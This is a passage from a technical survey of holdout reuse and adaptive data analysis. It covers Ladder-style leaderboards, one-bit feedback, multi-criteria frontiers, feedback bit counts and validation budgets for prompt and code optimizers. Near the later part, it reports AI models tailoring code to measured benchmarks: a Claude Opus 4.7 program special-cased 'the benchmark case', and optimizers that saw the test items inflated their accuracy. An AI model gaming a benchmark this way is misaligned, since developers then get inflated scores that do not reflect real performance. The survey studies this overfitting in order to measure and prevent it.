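The same link could refute the conjecture. If k adaptive queries always required about √k/τ² tasks, even for as few as 1/(3τ) queries, then a leaderboard would need about τ^(−5/2) tasks, and the Shaky Ladder's rate would be the best possible. Lyu and Talwar (2024) explain in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* that researchers have proved the √k/τ² bound only for mechanisms that are accurate on the sample as well as on the population. For mechanisms that only have to be accurate on the population, the proven requirement is √k/τ, which is too weak to settle the question. Lyu and Talwar came closer with an attack that needs few rounds of adaptivity but many queries in each. In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi still gave τ^(−5/2) and τ^(−2) as the upper and lower bounds for a leaderboard with a single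 score.

### One bit per query

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reduce the Ladder's reply to a single bit. The mechanism stores the best held-out score without revealing it and returns only "improved" or "not improved" to the analyst. It uses no margin or rounding. Instead, whoever runs the search sets a maximum number of queries T and a maximum number of improvements K beforehand, and the search stops when it reaches either.

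The bound follows from counting where the improvements can fall. The first candidate has nothing to beat, so its reply is always "improved". If a later candidate is the j-th improvement, the other j − 2 improvements between the first and this one, and this one itself, must have come at some j − 1 of the remaining T − 1 queries. That leaves at most

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

possibilities, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each possibility determines one candidate, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a half-width for the j-th improvement of

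τ_j = √(ln(2N_j/β_j) / 2n),

where the failure probabilities β_j add up to β. All the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − β.

Bertran, Roth and Wu used 50 queries, at most seven improvements and 95% confidence, with the 5% error probability split evenly over the seven improvements. The table gives the half-widths for 5,000 tasks (the size of their smallest validation sets) and for the company's 500 tasks.

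| Improvement | Possible positions (N_j) | Half-width, 5,000 tasks | Half-width, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points | 7.5 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points | 9.8 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 12.4 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points | 13.4 points |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points | 14.2 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 14.9 points |

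For comparison, 50 candidates fixed in advance would have a half-width of 2.8 points on 5,000 tasks. Adaptivity adds less than two points to the half-width here. Without a limit on improvements, the 50 replies could form 2⁴⁹ transcripts, and the half-width would be 6.1 points.

The one-bit version also gives a narrower interval than the original Ladder in the earlier example. With 4,000 tasks, 1,000 queries and at most seven improvements, the half-width at the seventh improvement is 7.1 points, compared with 22.1 points under Theorem 3.1. Most of the difference comes from limiting the number of improvements to seven. The original theorem allows for as many as the step size permits, and each of them also reveals a score.

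When the score is accuracy, the intervals can be narrower still. Hoeffding's inequality is based on the largest possible variance, which occurs at a score of 50%. Bertran, Roth and Wu replace it with a tail bound for right-or-wrong outcomes that depends on the observed score. The half-width is multiplied by roughly √(4p(1 − p)), where p is the score. For an image classifier with about 94% accuracy on 5,000 examples, the interval at the last improvement narrowed from 4.7 points on either side of the score to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above. At the company's score of 70%, the interval narrows by only about 8%.

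The one-bit version has no margin, so a candidate that gets one more task right than the previous best uses up one of the budgeted improvements. In a run of 50 equally good candidates, an average of 4.5 would count as improvements by luck alone, if ties are rare. A company could save its budget for larger gains by requiring a margin, and the same bound would hold because the reply would still be one bit.

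These intervals require withholding from the search how large an improvement was, or how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. In experiments with AI agents, withholding this information did not noticeably hurt the results.

The guarantee also requires fixing T and K before the search, because choosing them after seeing how it went would invalidate the union bound. Exact scores must stay hidden until the search is over, and a second search on the same tasks has to account for the first. Suppose the company has 5,000 tasks and starts a new 50-query search from the winner of the old one. The numbers of possible transcripts for the two searches multiply, so the half-width at the second search's seventh improvement is 6.2 points instead of 4.7. If a developer also looked up the first winner's exact score before setting up the second search, the half-width rises to 6.9 points.

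## What if a benchmark reports many scores?

A search that receives only "improved" or "not improved" as feedback needs a single score, but most pipelines have to satisfy several criteria. The company wants accurate answers to both billing and technical questions, a low cost per answer, and no leaks of customers' private data. People weigh these criteria differently. Suppose an expensive version of the pipeline gets 76% right at 4 cents a question and a cheap one gets 73% right at 1 cent. The expensive version wins by 74 to 72.5 if a cent is worth half a point of accuracy, but the cheap version wins by 71 to 68 if a cent is worth two points.

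Each weighting therefore has its own "best so far". Some searches avoid choosing a weighting. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the code around a language model and returns a Pareto frontier of accuracy and context length. A version of the code is on the frontier if no other version is at least as good on every criterion and better on one.

The Ladder protects a held-out set because a single score can beat its previous best by a clear margin only a limited number of times. Allouah and Duchi asked how much of this protection remains when a benchmark has many scores that can each reach a new best.

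### From log k to √k

In this model, a benchmark has d criteria, each measured as a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better. A candidate's profile is the list of its d average losses over the population. In each of k rounds, the analyst submits a candidate and a weighting, which is a set of d non-negative weights that add up to 1. The mechanism must estimate the lowest weighted loss among the candidates submitted so far. With probability at least 1 − β, all k estimates must be within τ of the true values.

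For small fixed values of τ and β, the number of tasks this requires grows as

- log k, if the number of criteria is fixed, and
- √k, if the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k.

At that point the Ladder has lost its advantage, because √k is the rate for answering k arbitrary adaptive queries. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Between the two regimes, the penalty for adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Reaching the worst case doesn't take many criteria, because log k is small even when k is large.

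### Frontier capacity

This result depends on frontier capacity. For a margin γ, frontier capacity is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each one beats all the earlier ones by at least γ under some allowed weighting.

Allouah and Duchi give an example with three profiles, which could be three versions of the company's pipeline:

| Version | Error on billing questions | Error on technical questions | Weighting that favours it | Its weighted error | Best earlier weighted error |
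|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | half and half | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | technical only | 10% | 40% |

Every new version wins by at least 10 points under its own weighting, so the sequence counts towards the capacity at a margin of 0.1. If a leaderboard always weighted the two kinds of question equally, version 3 would have an error of 50% and would leave the leaderboard unchanged.

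With more criteria, such sequences can become very long. Suppose there are ten categories of question, and each version is right on 80% of the tasks in five categories and 60% in the other five. There are 252 ways to choose the five strong categories, so there are 252 possible versions. All of them have an overall accuracy of 70%, so a leaderboard for overall accuracy would update once. But if a user counts only the five categories where a particular version is strong, that version beats each of the others by at least 4 points. A single score could rise by 4 points at most 25 times in going from 0% to 100%.

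In this example, the margin shrinks as the number of categories grows. Allouah and Duchi keep it constant by choosing profiles from an error-correcting code, a set of strings in which any two differ in many places. The number of profiles still grows exponentially with d, so about log k criteria are enough to give each of k submissions a weighting under which it wins.

The allowed weightings matter as much as the number of criteria. If users can compare candidates on only one criterion at a time, the capacity is 1 + d⌊1/γ⌋, or 201 for ten criteria and a margin of 5 points. The lower bound then reaches the √k scale only when the number of criteria is of order k. Ten separate rankings are therefore much safer, in the worst case, than one ranking whose weights every user can adjust.

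### Why a large capacity is costly

The lower bound comes from a reduction that turns any accurate multi-criteria leaderboard into a mechanism for answering arbitrary adaptive queries. Suppose an analyst wants the population average μ of a quantity g that lies between −1 and 1 on each task. The analyst takes the next profile b in a long sequence with margin γ, along with the weighting w that favours b. The analyst then submits a candidate whose profile is a slightly compressed version of b, with (γ/4)(1 + g) added to its loss on every criterion.

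This shift is too small to use up the margin, so the candidate is still the best so far under w, whatever μ turns out to be. The correct reply is therefore

(1 − γ/2)·⟨w, b⟩ + (γ/4)(1 + μ),

where ⟨w, b⟩ is the weighted loss of b. The analyst knows everything in this formula except μ and can solve for it. An error of τ in the reply becomes an error of 4τ/γ in μ. For the next query, the analyst moves on to the next profile and weighting.

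A leaderboard with one score can give only a few such answers before it reaches its ceiling, but with several scores, the number of answers is limited only by the number of candidates, k, and the frontier capacity. Answering m adaptive queries takes at least about √m tasks. Up to constants, a leaderboard with several scores therefore needs at least √min(k, capacity) tasks, plus the usual (log k)/τ² for picking the best of k candidates.

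Hiding the scores does not avoid this problem. If the leaderboard names only the approximate winner under each weighting, the analyst can still submit two candidates with the same profile, one with the unknown average μ and the other with a known threshold. The winner shows which of the two values is lower, so the analyst can find μ by binary search, using a new profile for each comparison.

Allouah and Duchi simulated submitting 4,096 predictors that guessed at random on 2,000 examples. When each submission had its own weighting of 36 criteria, the 90th-percentile error was more than four times as large as with one fixed weighting.

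### The Frontier Ladder

The mechanism that nearly matches the lower bound is the Frontier Ladder, which extends Hardt's Shaky Ladder to several criteria. It keeps a list of noisy profiles and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the candidate's average held-out loss on every criterion.
2. Find the allowed weighting under which it improves most on the best profile in the list.
3. Add noise to this comparison. If the improvement is below a threshold of about τ/20, leave the list unchanged.
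4. Otherwise, add Gaussian noise to each of the d losses and put the resulting profile on the list.
5. Reply with the lowest weighted loss on the list under the weighting that the analyst requested.

Step 2 has to consider every allowed weighting, not just the requested one. Suppose the list contains (0, 1) and a candidate with profile (1, 0) arrives while the analyst is asking only about the first criterion. The candidate looks useless, but it would be by far the best if someone later asked about the second.

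As in Thresholdout, comparisons that fall below the threshold use up almost none of the holdout's protection. The frontier capacity limits how many comparisons can exceed the threshold, so the number of tasks needed grows roughly as the square root of the capacity. When the capacity is larger than k, ignoring the geometry and answering each request with a general mechanism for adaptive queries works better, because that needs only about √k tasks.

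The theory does not yet give usable numbers. For an error of 10 points and only two criteria, the general formula allows about 160,000 updates, a limit most searches never reach. With d criteria, the number of tasks grows as τ^(−d/2−2), up to logarithms, or τ⁻⁷ for ten criteria. Allouah and Duchi ask for simpler mechanisms that work at realistic sample sizes.

### The prompt-router experiments

They also tested whether the weakness appears on real benchmarks, using stored results from four collections of language-model tests: HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, both from Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models; LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions; and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the tasks into a small calibration set, a reused set that gave the attacker feedback, and a held-out set.

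For each benchmark, the attacker used the calibration set to pick two models that tended to fail on different tasks, such as Grok 4 and o3 on HELM Capabilities. It then submitted thousands of routers that sent each prompt to one model or the other at random. The final router followed the majority vote of the routers that had scored well, as in the boosting attack. The attack required no new model calls because the two models' answers were already scored.

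Under scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if that score was a new record. Under Pareto feedback, it saw a router's scores on all the criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The table shows the results over 250 random divisions of the tasks, with Pareto feedback first in each pair.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused tasks | Submissions | Random routers revealed | Score gap (points) | False winners |
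|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 1,018 / 2.2 | 6.36 / 3.86 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 529 / 2.3 | 10.54 / 7.22 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 12,964 / 0.01 | 4.62 / 2.00 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 1,787 / 1.8 | 11.93 / 3.48 | 100% / 61% |
| Average | | | | | 8.36 / 4.14 | 95% / 49% |

The score gap is the 90th percentile of the largest difference between the best overall score published so far and the best on the held-out tasks. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the genuine models on the reused tasks but not on the held-out tasks. No final router ranked first on the held-out tasks.

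The number of revealed routers explains most of the difference. On HELM Lite, which has ten criteria, about 40% of the random routers scored well enough on some combination of criteria to be revealed. Hardly any beat the best overall score so far, so the scalar attacker had almost no routers to combine. Scalar feedback still did badly on LiveBench, where only 204 tasks were reused and a few lucky routers could inflate the score considerably.

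Requiring a clear margin helps only partly. When a router had to beat every earlier submission by more than half a point under some weighting, the rate of false winners on HELM Capabilities fell to 67% under Pareto feedback and 8% under scalar feedback. Larger margins lowered the rate further but began to hide genuine improvements.

Allouah and Duchi say that these attacks show that a vulnerability exists, but not how often it arises in ordinary development. Few developers would submit 30,000 random routers between two models chosen for their complementary errors. But all four benchmarks have public results for individual tasks, which give more information than the attacker used. The experiments also weaken one reason for confidence. Blum and Hardt had suggested that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder, but that argument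 assumes there is a single "best".

### How many bits richer feedback carries

Many optimizers receive far more than a score for each criterion. *HarnessFlow* (2026), for example, describes one that uses accumulated validation scores and execution traces, which record what the pipeline did on each task. The description-length bound shows how much less trustworthy this could make validation scores in the worst case. The table applies the bound to the company's 500 tasks, with 95% confidence.

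| Reply to each query | Bits per reply | Half-width after one reply | Half-width after ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved or not | 1 | 6.6 points | 10.3 points |
| Exact overall score | 9 | 10.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Exact scores in ten categories of 50 tasks | 57 | 20.7 points | 63.0 points |
| Right or wrong on every task | 500 | 59.2 points | no guarantee |
| Text report of 8,000 tokens | up to 133,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

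The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which gives 16.6 bits per token. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation produces about 2,000 tokens of feedback in OPRO, 8,000 in GEPA and up to 10 million in their own system.

Collecting more tasks does not solve the problem with per-task feedback. With n tasks, each reply has n bits, so the half-width never falls below √(ln 2/2), or 59 points. Per-task feedback also makes attacks easier. If the tasks are yes/no questions, a candidate that answers "yes" to everything reveals the complete answer key in one reply, whereas the linear scan needs 501 queries with exact overall scores. Similarly, suppose two versions each score 70% and disagree on 100 tasks. A router that looks up which version got each task right scores 80% on the validation set but may gain nothing on new questions.

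Noise is also less effective when the scores are more detailed. Laplace noise with a scale of 4 points hides one task's influence on an average over 500 tasks. Hiding it equally well in the average for a 50-task category requires a scale of 40 points.

These counts are upper limits, and real feedback usually carries much less. If a new version changes the result on 25 of the 500 tasks, identifying those tasks takes about 140 bits. A long trace consists mostly of the model's own words.

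It also matters which part of the pipeline receives information from the validation set. GEPA keeps a candidate if it is the best on at least one validation task, so it uses per-task results. But *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) notes that the model that rewrites the prompt never receives the validation inputs and outputs. Its traces come from a separate set of training tasks, and the validation results only influence which prompt it revises next.

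That passes on much less information. Suppose a search like this runs for 20 steps and revises one earlier prompt at each step. At step t there are at most t prompts to choose from, so the choices take at most log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits in total, and picking the final winner takes about 4 more. With 500 tasks, the half-width is 22 points. If the model that rewrites the prompt read all 20 lists of per-task results, it would receive 10,000 bits.

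Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, makes the same kind of calculation for language models that write programs for graphics processors. The benchmark tasks in the example had three test configurations. Certifying the result of a ten-round search to within a tenth of the score range would require about 530 configurations with one-bit feedback, and about 67,000 with the detailed speed measurements that the models received.

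### What optimizers do with richer feedback

Developers supply traces because traces help the search. *EMHO* (2026), which optimizes the code around an agent that navigates simulated rooms, reports a score of 76.7 when the optimizer received traces and the history of earlier changes, and 63.3 when it received only the current code and its score. In Lee and colleagues' text-classification experiment, the best version reached 56.7% with full traces and 41.3% with scores alone. Both comparisons use scores on the search tasks, so they can't distinguish real improvement from overfitting. Lee and colleagues did find a real improvement on separate test data, where their chosen version scored 48.6% and the best hand-designed one scored 40.9%. For agentic coding, however, they searched and reported on the same 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2, arguing that splitting such a small benchmark would weaken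 the search.

An optimizer can raise its score much further when it reads the tasks on which it is scored, as a small diagnostic in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) shows. They optimized a prompt for deciding whether a statement is hearsay under US law. When the optimizer could not see the 64 test items, accuracy on them rose from 68.8% to 73.4%. When it received the same items as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%.

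Their main experiments were less extreme. The optimizer received a report of which validation items its last edit had fixed or broken, but its instructions prohibited reusing any item's scenario. Over 17 runs, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test. The validation sets had only 14 to 32 items, so luck in choosing the best prompt could account for much of the gap. In one task, removing the report made no detectable difference to test accuracy, which fell 5.3 points with the report and 5.7 without it.

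Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, compared GEPA with MIPROv2, which searches a fixed set of proposed instructions by their validation scores. On a question-classification benchmark with 16 validation items, validation scores overstated GEPA's gain by 26.5 points and MIPROv2's by 5.5. With 256 items, GEPA's overstatement disappeared. The difference at 16 items fits the idea that per-task selection overfits more, but GEPA had also accumulated 91 candidates in those runs, while MIPROv2 had run only 24 trials. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what Hu and Tang's formula predicted from picking the luckiest candidate. GEPA's prompts still improved on its starting prompt, by 18.5 points on held-out items even with the smallest validation set.

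The clearest cases of tailoring come from Gallego's experiment. Of 53 improvements the models found, 16 did not carry over to a configuration they had not been measured on. Gallego attributes nine of these to code tuned specifically for the measured configurations. One program, by Claude Opus 4.7, had a fast path for what the model called "the benchmark case". It ran eight times as fast as the starting program on that case and 10% slower elsewhere. Gallego did not run the search with less detailed feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that detailed feedback caused the tailoring. The unseen configurations were also deliberately different from the measured ones, so the bounds above, which cover only new tasks of the same kind, don't apply to them.

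Rich feedback seems to do less harm when it comes from tasks that don't decide which candidate wins. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, varied what the model that rewrites the prompt could read, and used a separate calibration set to pick the winner. Showing the model only failed training examples raised test accuracy by an average of 8.0 points across five datasets, compared with 1.4 points when it saw no examples. It also tied for the best average rank on the gap between calibration and test gains. The study ran only one search per dataset and strategy, and most of the 8.0 points came from a single mathematics benchmark. Still, the result agrees with *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, in which agents lost little or no performance when the validation set returned only one bit per query.

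## How many selection queries can a held-out task set absorb?

A mechanism that adds noise can answer about n² adaptive queries from n tasks if the allowed error stays fixed. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that, in the worst case, no efficient mechanism can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries. A mechanism is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the number of tasks and the length of their descriptions. According to Jung and colleagues, Thomas Steinke and Ullman lowered the n³ limit in 2015 to essentially the n² that noise achieves.

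### Tracing the tasks behind the answers

The proof uses fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced for watermarking digital content. Suppose a film studio hides a different pattern of marks in each subscriber's copy. If some subscribers combine their copies to make a pirate version, it keeps every mark that all their copies share. With enough marks, the studio can identify at least one of the pirates.

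In the attack, every possible task is a subscriber, and the n held-out tasks are the pirates. Each query assigns a random 0 or 1 to every possible task. The mechanism must answer with roughly the average over the whole population, but it has only the values on its own n tasks, so its answers lean towards those values. The analyst looks for a task whose values match the answers unusually well, since that task is almost certainly in the held-out set. The analyst then leaves it out of later queries and repeats the procedure. After about n rounds of n² queries each, the analyst has found nearly all the held-out tasks, so the mechanism has only a handful left to base its answers on, and the analyst can easily find a query that it answers badly.

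A mechanism could get past this limit by working out a query's values on tasks it doesn't hold. Hardt and Ullman prevent this with encryption. Each possible task contains a secret key, and the analyst encrypts the query's value on each task with that task's key, so the mechanism can read only the values for its own tasks. The theorem therefore assumes that secure encryption exists, and it applies to mechanisms that can't break that encryption. If the task descriptions are long enough, about n³ bits, the theorem holds even for mechanisms with unlimited computing power.

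The attack needs a large number of possible tasks. If n is much larger than that number, the sample is nearly a copy of the population, and its averages are accurate for any query. Hardt and Ullman's example of a vulnerable dataset is a genetic study with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. A set of a few hundred tasks written in ordinary language is similar, because the number of possible tasks is far larger than the set.

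Real customer questions don't contain secret keys, however. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives an efficient mechanism for which the number of tasks needed grows only as log k. The mechanism must be able to sample from a known distribution, and no task can be more than 1/λ times as likely in the population as in that distribution. It keeps a sketch that predicts the answer to each query and revises the sketch only when a prediction is clearly wrong on the sample. The number of revisions has a limit that doesn't depend on k, so a short transcript describes the whole search and the counting argument applies.

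A population qualifies if anyone can sample its questions and only the yes/no answers are unknown, which gives λ = 1/2. A company with a huge archive of unlabelled yes/no questions would be close to this. But the number of labelled tasks needed grows as 1/τ⁴, so halving the error τ takes sixteen times as many.

### The price of accuracy

The n² limit describes how the number of queries grows with n at a fixed error. Until recently, it was unclear how the number of tasks needed depends on the error. Answering k queries to within error τ takes about √k/τ² tasks with Gaussian noise, while the proven minimum was about √k/τ + 1/τ². In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues closed this gap in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* with a mechanism that matches the minimum up to logarithmic factors. They verified their results in Lean, a system for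 computer-checked proofs. For 10,000 queries and an error of 5 points, the old formula gives 40,000 tasks and the new one 2,400, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The saving comes from weaker privacy. In the standard analysis, ε has to be about as small as τ, because the replies can be wrong by about ε on new tasks. Gribelyuk and colleagues let ε be a constant for the tasks that produce the replies. The transcript can then distort the sample noticeably, but only within limits, and they prove that some set of nearly equal weights on the tasks would undo the distortion for every query asked. The mechanism doesn't know these weights, so it has to learn them from its mistakes:

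1. It divides the tasks into several blocks. The first block answers each query with a weighted average, plus some noise.
2. Before the answer goes out, each block privately compares its own weighted average with that of the next block. As in Thresholdout, agreement costs almost nothing.
3. If two neighbouring blocks disagree, the mechanism adjusts their weights to bring their averages closer, then starts the comparisons again.
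4. The last block always keeps equal weights.

Each block needs about a quarter as many corrections as the one before it, so it can have twice as much privacy protection without needing more tasks. The last block has enough protection to be accurate on its own.

Mechanisms that only have to be right about the population don't always need √k/τ² tasks, although Lyu and Talwar had hoped to prove that they do. The new mechanism, which Lyu helped to invent, needs fewer, and its replies can be right about the population while being noticeably wrong about the held-out tasks.

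The result also rules out the possible refutation of Hardt's leaderboard conjecture, because that refutation required √k/τ² to be a true minimum. Gribelyuk and colleagues also describe an extension that checks many proposed answers, where the number of tasks needed depends mainly on how many answers it rejects. If the extension can handle a leaderboard's checks, where the score changes about 1/τ times, the leaderboard would need about 1/τ² tasks, the rate Hardt conjectured.

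None of this helps a company with 500 tasks. Neighbouring blocks have to agree to within τ/(4p), where τ is the error and p is the number of blocks. With four blocks and an error of 5 points, that is 0.3 points. Measuring a pass rate near 50% with a standard error that small takes about 26,000 tasks.

### Mechanisms without randomness

Most mechanisms for general adaptive queries add random noise. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that some randomness is unavoidable if the analyst has unlimited computing power, because such an analyst can make any deterministic mechanism fail after about n log n queries.

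The attack is easiest to follow when the mechanism's answer depends only on the query's values on its held-out tasks. The analyst numbers all N possible tasks and considers queries of the form "is the task's number at most j?" For any held-out set, the answer must be about 0 when j is 0 and about 1 when j is N. Raising j by one can change the answer only if the held-out set contains the newly included task, which is true of a small fraction of all possible sets. So for some j, about half of the possible sets would produce an answer above 0.5. The analyst finds this j by simulating the mechanism on every possible set, then submits that query. Whatever the answer, it eliminates about half of the sets. The analyst repeats this until only one set is left, then submits a query that is 1 on that set's tasks and 0 on all others.

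The paper's first version, from July 2026, covered general mechanisms only under restrictive conditions. The researchers obtained the stronger proof using ChatGPT (Astra 6). The paper also shows that a mechanism with b random bits fails after about n log n + b queries, so answering n² queries takes on the order of n² random bits.

A deterministic mechanism can still answer about n² queries against analysts with limited computing power. It extracts a few random bits from the tasks and stretches them with a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. Prompt optimizers and AI agents have limited computing power, so ordinary pseudorandom noise is enough against them. The theorem also doesn't affect the Ladder, which isn't designed to answer every query.

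### Related tasks and few rounds

With correlated tasks, the limit on how many queries added noise can support falls from about n² to about n. Rapoport and colleagues also prove that suitable noise can support nearly n queries. Their results cover only queries that would be reliable if fixed in advance. Some restriction like this is necessary, because if all 500 questions came from one randomly chosen customer, even a single query fixed in advance could be far off. It isn't known whether a mechanism that does more than add noise could exceed the limit of about n.

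The number of rounds (times the analyst can react to answers) matters as much as the number of queries. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem that for k queries in r rounds on n examples, some mechanism has an error of about r√(log k)/√n, compared with k^(1/4)/√n for Gaussian noise. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 queries the first error is smaller only if there are at most two rounds.

Suppose whoever runs the search decides when each round ends and gives every round its own tasks. With n tasks split across r rounds and k queries in total, the error is about √(r log k/n). This is smaller than the error from adding noise for up to four rounds with 1,000 queries, and for up to about 70 rounds with a million. These comparisons ignore constant factors, which favour separate tasks even more.

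Grouping queries into rounds offers little protection if every round uses the same tasks. Lyu and Talwar's attack needs only about τ² rounds per query, where τ is the error. For an error of 10 points (τ = 0.1), an attack with 10,000 queries would take about 100 rounds of 100 queries each, up to constants.

### Budgets for four sizes

The table gives the half-width of a 95% guarantee in percentage points. Every row except the first is for a search with 50 queries.

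| Method | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 5,000 tasks | 50,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, scored once | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 50 candidates fixed in advance | 19.5 | 8.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Two rounds of 25, each with half the tasks | 27.6 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| One-bit Ladder, 1st improvement | 16.8 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| One-bit Ladder, 7th improvement | 33.2 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Exact scores, fully adaptive | none | 55.5 | 20.5 | 7.3 |
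| Fresh tasks for every query | none | 61.6 | 19.5 | 6.2 |
| Gaussian noise, fully adaptive | none | none | 33.0 | 10.4 |

"None" means the bound exceeds 100 points. The Ladder rows use the formula from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* with at most seven improvements. The bound for exact scores comes from counting the possible transcripts when each task is scored right or wrong, and the row for noise uses the best bound from Jung and colleagues.

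Exact scores do about as well as fresh tasks, as their rates suggested. Noise, despite its better rate, does worst at all four sizes.

Splitting the tasks across two rounds works surprisingly well. The company could score 25 candidates on 250 of its tasks, show the optimizer the full results, including which tasks each candidate got wrong, and then score 25 new candidates on the other 250. All 50 scores would lie within 12.3 points of their population scores. Only the second round's results have to stay hidden until the search has submitted its last candidate.

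The table's calculation can also be reversed to find how many queries a given set allows. With 500 tasks and an allowed error of 10 points, the company could test 550 candidates fixed in advance, but only two if every query needed fresh tasks. The one-bit Ladder allows nine queries if up to seven can be improvements, 20 if up to three can, and 276 if only one candidate may beat the first. With 5,000 tasks, it allows about 20 million queries with up to seven improvements. Because k enters the calculation through a logarithm, making a slightly undersized set several times larger takes it from allowing almost no search to allowing nearly any.

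Many agent benchmarks are near the small end. With the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2, the half-width is 14.4 points for a single candidate scored once and 35.2 points for the seventh improvement in a 50-query Ladder. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software, has 500 tasks, the same as the company. The validation sets in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* were much larger, including 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, 25,000 for ImageNet and 50,000 census records. Those sizes are practical when each task is one labelled example that a model classifies in milliseconds. An agent task may need its own software environment and many minutes of computing, so agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks.

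### When noise overtakes splitting

Jung and colleagues compare Gaussian noise with splitting for an error of 10 points and 95% confidence that all the answers are that accurate. Solving their formula numerically gives these query budgets:

| Tasks | Fresh tasks for every query | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 118 | 42 |
| 145,000 | about 310 | about 310 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,800 | about 11,000 |

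So noise begins to pay at about 145,000 tasks, far fewer than earlier proofs required.

A sharper proof might lower it further, but probably not by much. Rogers and colleagues looked for the query that would cause the most error against Gaussian noise on 5,000 data points. Even after 50,000 queries, the error it caused was within a factor of 2.5 of the limit they had proven. The guarantee for this mechanism is wide mostly because it has to cover an analyst who is trying to overfit, so a narrower interval would have to rely on the fact that most analysts are not trying to.

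### Guess and Check

Guess and Check, the method Rogers and colleagues propose, does this without assuming anything about the analyst. It divides the held-out data into a guess set and a smaller or larger holdout, in whatever proportion suits the problem. For each query, some procedure uses the guess set to produce an estimate and an error margin. The procedure can be any heuristic, such as noise far too weak for the worst-case theorems. The holdout then decides whether the guess is acceptable:

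1. Work out how accurate the holdout score is for this query, allowing for everything earlier checks might have revealed. Call this tolerance τₕ.
2. If the estimate is within τ − τₕ of the holdout score, where τ is the guessed margin, return the guess unchanged.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score, rounded coarsely enough that the margin τ is still valid, and count one failure.

The tolerance comes from a union bound over transcripts, as with SparseValidate. A passed check reveals almost nothing, so the transcript records only which checks failed and the rounded replies. The method divides the failure probability β over an infinite sequence of queries, with smaller shares for later queries, so the analyst doesn't have to choose k in advance.

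Suppose the holdout has 5,000 tasks and every guess has a margin of 6 points. If no guess has failed by the 50th query, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tolerance of 3.5 points, so a guess passes if it is within 2.5 points of the holdout score. If guesses had failed at the 10th and 30th queries, the tolerance would be 5.4 points, and a guess would have to be within 0.6 points to pass. One or two more failures would raise the tolerance to at least 6 points, and the company would have to accept a wider margin.

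The method therefore works as long as the guesses are usually right. In experiments by Rogers and colleagues, its intervals were orders of magnitude better than the best worst-case bounds for a plausible sequence of queries, and they beat splitting the data even at modest sample sizes. With 500 holdout tasks, the tolerance at the 50th query is 11.2 points even if no guess has failed, so for the company the method would be no better than two rounds with separate tasks.

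### Counting the tasks that really differ

All these budgets assume n independent tasks. Benchmarks often contain groups of related ones, such as several bugs from one software project or several questions about one document. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, replace n with an effective sample size. If πg is the share of the score that comes from group g, it is

n_eff = 1 / Σ πg².

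For 500 tasks in 50 groups of ten, n_eff is 50, and the half-width for a single candidate rises from 6.1 to 19.2 points. Uneven groups can lower n_eff further. If 100 of the 500 tasks come from one project and the other 400 are unrelated, n_eff is 24.

This formula allows for any dependence within a group, including the case where a candidate passes all of the group's tasks or none. Real groups are usually less extreme. If each group has m tasks and the results of any two tasks in a group have correlation ρ, the usual formula from survey statistics gives an effective sample size of n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the company's 500 tasks would be equivalent to about 135 independent tasks.

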